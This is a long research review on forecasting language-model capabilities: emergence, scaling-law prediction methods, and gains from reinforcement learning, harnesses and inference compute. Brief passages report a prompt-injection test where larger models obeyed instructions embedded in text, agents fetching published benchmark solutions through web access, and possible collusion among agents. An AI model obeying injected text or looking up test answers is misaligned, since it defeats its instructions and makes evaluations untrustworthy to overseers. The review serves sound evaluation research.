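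Their own experiment gives the best evidence that scoring does not fully explain sudden gains. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and common-sense inference, performance improved steadily from the beginning. The other four tasks were exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages. On these, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold was about the same for all four tasks and did not depend on the model's size.

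For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and found the same threshold, a loss of 2.2. Performance climbed gradually below that threshold, so the change is better described as a bend in the curve than a leap. Like other loss figures, 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenization.

### When only complete success counts

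Even when all-or-nothing scoring causes the jump, it may be the right way to score the task. A program with one faulty line may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number may go to the wrong person. If a cyberattack needs ten steps, a model that completes nine of them may achieve nothing. Partial credit would show gradual improvement on such a task, even though the danger rose from negligible to serious over a small range of per-step accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, writing that the best score arguably depends on what people care about.

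So a jump can still be harmful even if it is an artefact of scoring. Testers may get some warning, though, because measuring the steps separately can show improvement while the overall success rate is still close to zero. To do this, they need to know what the steps are and have a way to mark each one.

Testing a model with a single all-or-nothing attempt can also understate the danger. At a per-step accuracy of 0.8, a model completes all ten steps 11 percent of the time. Someone who can make 20 independent attempts, and can tell which of them worked, has about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A person who corrects the model's mistakes along the way would need fewer attempts. How suddenly a danger arrives therefore depends partly on how people use the model.

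### Identical runs with different results

Most scaling graphs show one training run at each model size. But training involves chance, because a random seed (a number given to the software) sets the model's initial parameters and often the order of its data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers train the same model many times and change only the seed.

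Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. But the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. On a similar counting task, plotting the results for a single seed across all model sizes could show a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the seed.

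This explanation differs from a mirage because each model either has the ability or lacks it, while the chance of acquiring it changes smoothly. The models still fell into these two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure of error. The task also required a minimum size, as one-layer models never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. But some models succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did.

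Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the evidence for larger models is indirect. Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its final layers to random values, and trained it further on news mixed with different proportions of MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the text, most runs scored near zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and one at chance or better. Above 20 percent, all runs reached at least roughly chance level. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10 percent.

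Much of that split reflects whether a model learned to answer with one of the options, a modest skill. Resetting layers also only approximates training from scratch. Still, the loss on ordinary training text formed a single, symmetrical cluster across the same 80 seeds. Some runs had made the jump in task performance while others with very similar overall loss had not.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same kind of luck in Pythia, a family of open models trained by other researchers. They examined five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a sequence from earlier in the text. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size learned it, but some smaller models never did. The skill appeared at unpredictable points during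 training, but on average earlier in larger models.

The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model uses for its next prediction. In the run they plotted, the model gave the right answer a very low probability until its attention settled into a useful pattern, such as attending to the previous occurrence of a word. The probability then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the later copy on the earlier one, the earlier copy recovered most of the missing performance. The jump is hard to attribute to the scoring method, because the probability itself rose sharply and the researchers could reproduce most of the gain by changing the attention patterns. However, the tasks are very simple and the models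 are tiny by current standards.

Other studies also report abrupt changes in continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several such measures changed at the same moment. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and others on how models memorise facts from a small collection of biographies mixed into a large body of web text. If the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. That transition was also visible in the loss.

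The survey also covers a seemingly contradictory result from Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 public models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Their curves were continuous, though wavy. But gradual change across thousands of models is what one would expect if each model improved suddenly at a different point. The models also differ in data, design and later training, which would blur any threshold they shared. A smooth curve for the whole population is therefore little help in predicting whether the next model from a particular developer will have an ability.

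### What a forecaster can still predict

Du and colleagues' threshold could help with forecasting. Their smallest model crossed it using about one-eighteenth of the compute used to train the largest. A developer could find such a threshold by training a small model for a long time, then use a loss forecast to estimate when a larger run will cross it. This works only for thresholds that some model has already crossed. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none scored clearly above chance on the four difficult tasks. A developer with only those models would have seen flat scores and no sign that they were about to rise.

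Chance limits forecasts in a different way. If 70 percent of runs at a given size acquire an ability, the best available forecast for the next run is a 70 percent chance of acquiring it, however good the theory. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters should separately estimate how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run will perform. However, developers of the largest models usually have only one run to learn from.

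*From Approximation to Emergence* adds practical checks for claims of emergence. A test that mixes easy and hard questions can show a threshold that neither group shows separately, and a different prompt can make an ability seem to appear or disappear. A claim is stronger if it holds under a different scoring method, question set and prompt, and stronger still if researchers can point to a change inside the model.

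### When larger models do worse

All the forecasts so far assume that more scale will at least not make a model worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find exceptions, with a top prize of $100,000. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes and none met the standard for a larger prize. On the winning tasks, most of the model families in the contest showed inverse scaling, meaning that they performed worse as training compute increased. The models ranged from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP.

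Most of the tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models corrected the mistake more often, perhaps because they had learned more firmly what a proper sentence looks like. McKenzie and colleagues attributed other failures to undesirable patterns copied from the training text, misleading examples in the prompt, or an easier task contained within the real one. In one task of the last kind, they added "not" to ordinary questions, and models that ignored the "not" answered wrongly.

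Trends like these can reverse. GPT-4's success on hindsight neglect, one of the winning tasks, was an early example. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell as models grew, then recovered once they were large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on all eleven was either U-shaped or flat. This may be because a medium-sized model is good enough to do the easier task by mistake, while a larger model can recognise the intended task.

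Chance can also produce a dip. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the average among successful runs did not fall.

The reverse pattern, in which performance improves with scale and then gets worse, is more worrying for safety. McKenzie and colleagues found it in a task on prompt injection, where a model obeys an instruction contained in text it is supposed to process. The prompt told the model to ignore any such instructions. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have concluded that scaling was solving the problem.

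## How well task scores can be predicted before training

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding results showed that a developer can sometimes predict a task score from much smaller models, as long as those models solve some of the problems. Researchers have since tried this with many other tests and disagree about how often it works. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which tests they count and how much of the training recipe they hold fixed.

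### Two steps or one

The usual method is to forecast the model's loss first, because developers already know how to do that, and then predict task scores from the loss. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models.

1. The developer trains a series of small models and records the compute, loss and test score of each. It often measures the loss only on the correct answers to the test questions.
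2. It fits a curve from compute to loss.
3. It fits another curve from loss to score. This one is usually S-shaped, starting at the score for guessing and levelling off near the top.
4. It puts the planned compute into the loss curve, and the resulting loss into the score curve. The output is a predicted score.

Errors add up when a task score is predicted from a loss forecast. If a score rises from 30 to 80 percent as the loss falls by 0.2, an error of 0.02 in the loss forecast shifts the predicted score by about 5 percentage points.

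Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted scores directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted so that guessing scores zero. C is the training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each test. If a model has a Q of 30 percent and α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises Q to 47 percent, and a hundred times raises it to 62 percent.

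The Apple team fitted this formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The twelve tests covered common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a comparison of methods, the direct fits had an average error of 1.5 points and the two-step fits had one of more than 4, even in cases where the two-step curves had matched the small models better.

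The formula also extended to repeated attempts at programming problems, with an average error of just under 3 points.

These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mix of training data fixed, used 20 tokens per parameter for the main fits, left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, and tested models straight after pretraining. When they trained on ordinary web text without the added code and mathematics, scores on coding and mathematics tests stayed near chance. Their largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the compute of today's largest runs. They concluded that scores become predictable only above a minimum scale that varies by task.

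### How multiple-choice scoring weakens the link

Many of the tests that researchers try to forecast are multiple choice, and this format causes a problem of its own. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced it using five families of models and twelve tests. (The team included all three authors of the mirage argument.)

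To score a multiple-choice question, the software first takes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might have written. It then keeps only the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

At the start of this calculation, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability correlates strongly with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. After the rescaling, that share fell to 40 percent, and marking answers as right or wrong lowered it further.

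Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option. Even a perfect forecast of the 0.4 would not show whether the model will answer correctly.

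Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if a wrong option overtakes the correct one, so the shifts don't cancel out. A forecaster would need to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some sign that this might be possible, because right and wrong options tend to gain probability together, as Wei and colleagues had also found. But for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The Brier score, which the mirage paper had used to smooth out jumps, has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options.

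### Where the figure of 39 percent comes from

The best-known estimate of how often scores follow the loss in a simple way is that they do so on 39 percent of tasks. It comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, who reanalysed results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. They asked whether each task score followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss with an exponential function. It did on 18 of the 46, which is indeed 39 percent. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregular behaviour:

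- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction, for instance rising and then falling.
- Noisy: the score improves, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then climbs steeply.

The figure counts tasks with a simple curve, which is different from a success rate for forecasts. A breakthrough task counts as irregular here, although someone with results from before and after the climb in scores could fit an S-shaped curve to it. Even when existing results fall on a straight line, the next model's result may not.

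The trends also change easily, which is more worrying for a forecaster. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies that had ten tasks in common and overlapping training data. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in one study and went up and down in the other, which used fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The text used to measure the loss can also matter. On one reading test, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers measured loss on web text, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code.

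The paper's evidence from two earlier studies is limited, and it claims only that such laws are unreliable under current practice. This doesn't really contradict the Apple results, because Krajewski and colleagues used a single training recipe, chose popular tests, and ignored results near chance, which removed several causes of irregularity. A developer working under those conditions can forecast many scores. Someone who picks an arbitrary test and combines results from different studies first has to check that the scores follow a trend that can be extended.

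### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

If models with the same loss always had the same abilities, a developer could forecast loss instead of forecasting each ability separately. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is true on over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The researchers varied the training data, architecture, model size, training software settings and how text was split into tokens.

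Only the training data made a large difference to how well models with the same loss performed on the test questions. Models trained on the same data to the same loss scored almost equally, even when one was a transformer (the standard design for language models) and the other was Mamba, which works quite differently.

However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured performance as the loss on correct answers, which the work on multiple-choice scoring shows can be a poor guide to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, Mamba's loss improved smoothly while its accuracy never rose above chance.

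*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that average accuracy on five tests of reading and common sense followed a single curve against the loss, whatever the model's size and training strategy. For harder tests such as GSM8K, on which the small models scored close to chance, the study also used the loss on the reference answer instead of accuracy.

Loss does not always predict task performance, even when models are trained on the same data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that stops a model's parameters from growing too large. Some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks, and in three of the five groups of models, a model with a lower loss could do worse. Loss is an even poorer guide when comparing models from different developers, as expected when the training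 data differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that public models with the same loss varied in their task performance, and proposed giving more weight in the loss to the words that matter for a particular skill.

In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). They rely on it to compare model designs with little compute, which is probably its best use. It helps much less with predicting an ability that no model has yet. If the lowest loss so far is 1.9 and the next model should reach 1.8, no model with a loss of 1.8 exists to examine. Lourie and colleagues note that models of equal loss can share abilities that are still hard to know in advance.

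### Learning from other people's models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models, but hundreds of public ones exist. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a way to use these public models together, even though different developers had trained them in very different ways.

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard tests, such as MMLU.
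2. Summarise each model's scores in three numbers, using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models.
3. Using only the weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve from these three numbers to the score on the task of interest.
4. Put in the three numbers for a stronger model. The output is its predicted score on that task.

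The three numbers accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in standard scores across 77 models from 21 families. The first alone, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent. Within each family, it rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families got more ability from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues could therefore restate any model's ability as the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match it. This is one version of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted so that models trained in different ways can be compared.

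They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone, on four tasks from the original list of emergent abilities: two arithmetic tasks, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they used only models trained with less than a quarter of that compute, because the others already did too well for the test to be interesting. The supposed jumps looked like smooth but steep curves when the graph showed dozens of models instead of about five. The weaker models only had to do slightly better than guessing for the predictions to work.

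The method also predicted results on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. This is the result closest to the abilities that worry regulators, but the only models held back for the test were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 on the other.

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. This test is more convincing than most in the field because nobody could have adjusted the published formulas to fit the new results.

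However, these predictions used the stronger models' actual scores on the standard tests as inputs, so they show only that cheap tests can predict the result of an expensive one once a model exists. To forecast before training, a developer would also have to predict the three numbers from planned compute by extending the trend line for its own model family, which would add another source of error.

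### Teaching a small model the task

All these methods need at least some models that do better than chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case, in which every available model performs at chance.

Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. They noticed that a model which fails a task when simply asked to do it may succeed after fine-tuning, and that more examples let weaker models succeed. The procedure turns this into a forecast:

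1. Take checkpoints of a small model and fine-tune each on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
2. For each amount, find the loss at which fine-tuned models begin to beat chance.
3. Fit a curve showing how that loss changes with the amount of data.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that would fit in an ordinary prompt. The output is the loss at which future models should begin to do the task without fine-tuning, along with a range of uncertainty.

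Snell and colleagues made forecasts from checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. They could predict the turning point 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K, but only 1.9 times ahead on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 times ahead on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. If compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, these leads amount to 5 to 11 months. The shortest lead, on CommonsenseQA, is less than the six months OpenAI spent working on GPT-4's behaviour before release.

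They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. That margin is generous. It is twice the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, though losses on different data are only roughly comparable. Many of their forecasts came much closer.

They also tried a harder programming test, APPS, on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No such model existed, so they could not check the prediction.

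In principle this is the most useful method for dangerous abilities, because the aim is a warning while models still fail. But a developer would have to collect worked examples of the dangerous task and train a model on them, which is itself risky. Snell and colleagues also warned that fine-tuning may help less with agent tasks that combine many skills.

### Reading an expert's solution

Even when a model fails a task, its progress can be measured by showing it a correct solution and checking how well it predicts each word. A model that can't write a proof may still predict each line well from the lines before it. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use solutions written by experts or by stronger models. At each word, they record how much probability the model gave to the solution's actual next word, how highly it ranked that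 word, and how confident its prediction was. They combine these measurements in 80 ways and choose the combination that extrapolates most reliably from early checkpoints to later ones.

The evaluation used a single training run of an open model with 7 billion parameters. The method predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, using checkpoints only up to step 80,000, about one-eighteenth of the way there. Its typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for those from compute. It had the lowest error on only five of the ten tests, but it avoided the large errors that the other two methods made.

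Patel and colleagues also showed that loss is a poor way to compare models from different developers. They ranked 18 models on six demanding tests, including olympiad mathematics and graduate-level science. Loss on general web text correlated at only 0.36 with the true rankings, while a combination of their measures reached 0.81. They haven't shown that their method can extrapolate accuracy on those harder tests, or that it works for agent tasks or across model sizes.

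Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how task scores develop, using 144 public training runs with 66 tasks each. It takes the task scores from the first fifth of a new run, along with the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual words, and predicts a range of likely scores for the rest of the run. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped formulas, even though the researchers gave those formulas the true future loss. The range meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 78 percent, so the stated uncertainty was about right. Most of the other methods don't offer a tested range.

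### The best score a given amount of compute allows

A regulator may care less about the average model than about the best one someone could make with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates this upper boundary from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, many of which are the same base models further trained by different people. The method uses the base model's pretraining compute to estimate a score that 98 percent of models with that much compute should not exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary was 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on hard competition mathematics, and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

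The study fitted the boundary to earlier models and checked it against those released over the following three months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On mathematics the boundary kept rising, so an estimate of what a given amount of compute allows went out of date within months. The checks covered only models within the same range of compute as the earlier ones, so they did not test how well the boundary extends to larger models.

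### What a regulator could ask a developer to predict

The methods differ in how early they can give an answer, which matters a great deal to a regulator.

| Method | When it can give a forecast | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fit from compute (Krajewski and colleagues) | Before the run | 6.7 times the compute, twelve standard tests |
| Fine-tuning small models (Snell and colleagues) | Before the run | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute, four standard tests |
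| Upper boundary (*Prescriptive Scaling*) | Before the run | Models from the next three months, no increase in compute |
| Learned predictor (Hu and colleagues) | After a fifth of the run | The rest of the run, 66 tasks |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | During the run | 18 times further into one run, ten multiple-choice tests |
| Fits across public models (Ruan and colleagues) | After the model takes standard tests | Later and larger models, including on four "emergent" tasks |

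OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute, much further than any of the forecasts made before a training run, but it covered only one kind of score. None of these studies predicted a dangerous capability, so a regulator that required such a prediction today would have no track record by which to judge it.

It could reasonably ask for the following:

- Before a large run, the developer states the expected loss and the expected scores on a list of named tests, each with a range. It also states which smaller models it used and how their data and training differ from the planned run.
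- Where the smaller models do no better than chance, the developer says that it has no forecast, instead of predicting failure. If the ability is dangerous enough, the regulator could ask for a fine-tuning study on the largest existing model.
- At agreed points during the run, such as after the first fifth, the developer updates its forecasts using the checkpoints it has by then.
- After the run, the developer reports the results next to every forecast it made, including the ones that failed.

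Developers who already use scaling laws to plan their runs could do most of this with little extra work. Within a few model generations, regulators could tell from the record how often the forecasts are right. A large miss would be useful straight away. If a model scores 20 points higher than its developer expected on an ordinary programming test, the developer has misjudged something about it, and the regulator has a good reason to ask for more testing of its hacking abilities before release.

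## What training, tools and computing time add after pretraining

Krajewski and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, but almost nobody uses models at that stage. The developer first trains the model further and connects it to software that can search the web or run code, and someone then decides how long it can run on each task. A forecast from the pretraining run covers none of this. According to *AI software progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

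### Gains measured as training compute

It is hard to say whether five extra points on a mathematics exam are worth more than ten on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, got round this by converting every improvement into training compute. They called the result the compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
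2. Add the improvement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score.
4. The gain is C′ / C.

In one case, researchers trained a copy of a language model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the judge rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters using this method beat an ordinary fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the judge helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the judge used about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much computation as writing a single solution.

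Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original run. But they did no experiments of their own, and the measure is unreliable where more pretraining hardly helps. For one model trained further on scientific papers, a fitted line put the gain on a mathematics test at 1,700, and at 1.2 million when the model also wrote many solutions and submitted the most common answer. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. Gains can also be limited to certain tasks. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions was worth over 3,900 times the compute when human raters compared its responses, but gave no gain on many standard language tests.

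### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, like pretraining, changes the model's parameters. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied Davidson and colleagues' measure to some early reasoning models. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about nine times the pretraining compute. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10, and roughly half of that gain came from longer thinking rather than from the training. The training itself probably added less than 20 percent to the compute used.

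Later work has moved some scores much further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the best score attainable by models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of its data, which run from 2022 to 2026. That score rose from 3 to 94 percent on hard competition mathematics, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Better pretraining data may account for part of this, but anyone predicting the mathematics score from model size alone would have been badly wrong.

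Epoch AI thought it was hard to predict how much reasoning would help on a given test, and about 10 percent of the tests it examined showed essentially no benefit. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, got better predictions in a simpler setting. They pretrained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters, pretrained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. The result is promising, but the models are tiny by current standards.

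Forecasters would also like to know whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. If it only makes them reliable, testers can sample a pretrained model many times and find the coming ability among its rare successes. The evidence is mixed:

- On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues' models mostly learned to favour good moves they already preferred. On hard ones, they began to find correct moves that had been almost absent before.
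- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short run mainly taught a model to present its answers properly. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30 to 41 percent, even when the marking ignored presentation.
- *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found new ability only when pretraining had covered a task thinly and the practice problems lay at the edge of what the model could do. Some dangerous skills, which people rarely write about in public, might meet the first condition.

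### Agent software and tools

The software around a model is called a harness or scaffold. It contains the standing instructions, the tools the model can call, and the rules for shortening a conversation that has grown too long. Changing it does not change the model's parameters.

Access to tools makes a very large difference, because a model that can only write text cannot run a program and read the error message. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that their measure is meaningless for this comparison, since no amount of pretraining would close the gap. According to Goemans and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

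Researchers disagree about the effect of swapping one working harness for another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a set of software engineering tasks with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases on a public leaderboard where a different harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. In their data, harnesses explained more of the variation in scores at a given price than models did.

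In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) checked how much of this is chance. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, across many tests, scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between harnesses. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that neither product did better than METR's default harnesses.

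These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for cost and mostly compared one general harness with others built for a particular test, while Liu and Han compared three finished general-purpose products. An attacker who builds a harness for one kind of break-in may therefore gain more than Liu and Han's comparison suggests.

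Better models may gain less from a more elaborate harness. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a harness called OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The decline was not smooth for every family of models. Even the direction of a harness's effect is hard to predict, so for now a developer has to test combinations of model and harness. Liu and Han found that one harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with a Qwen model but led another harness by 14 with a DeepSeek model.

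### Longer computation at run time

A model with a larger token budget can plan for longer, test its work and recover from mistakes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They raised the budgets on five public tests well beyond the usual level and averaged the gains over six models:

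| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
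| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them rose by about 25 percent between 1 and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the small usual budget.

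Hacking is among the tasks where extra computation helps most, perhaps because an agent can try an attack and see whether it worked. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on two simulated networks rose steadily with the logarithm of run-time compute, with no plateau. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget barely improved one model's performance on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

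Goemans and colleagues consider this kind of gain especially promising to forecast. AISI has found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. But the data scatter widely around this trend, and AISI is still developing ways to predict the results of runs that use many tokens from runs that use few. Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones did, so a correction based on last year's models would probably be too small.

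### Many copies at once

The simplest way to use many copies of a model is to have each attempt the whole task separately. As with the ten-step task, many independent attempts can make success likely even when each one rarely succeeds. If each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Programming suits this method because tests can weed out bad answers. Davidson and colleagues describe a DeepMind coding system in which a model with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. They estimate that the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 100 times.

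McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among several attempts worked best on plain question answering and worst on tasks where the agent builds up work in a computer environment and each new attempt has to start that work over.

Copies can also cooperate by dividing up a job or checking each other's work. The formula does not apply to these teams because their members depend on one another. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that many such set-ups relied on elaborate prompts, and it expected developers to start training agents to work together, which could change the gains again. Goemans and colleagues add that agents may miscoordinate or collude in ways that no test of a single model can reveal, and they want better tests of whole groups.

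### Why a test gives a lower bound

A test measures what one method drew out of a model on one occasion. The elicitation gap is the difference between that result and what a better method could draw out. It can be large for mundane reasons. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent when the researchers connected it to the test minimally and 73.4 percent when they connected it properly. Because of this gap, Davidson and colleagues advised evaluators to use the best available enhancements, treat the result as a lower bound, and trigger safeguards some way below the dangerous level.

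The lower bound holds only if the test is sound. When Liu and Han first gave agents web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution in 71 percent of their attempts, which would have made the models look better than they were. Repeated runs of the same set-up can also differ by up to 6 points by chance.

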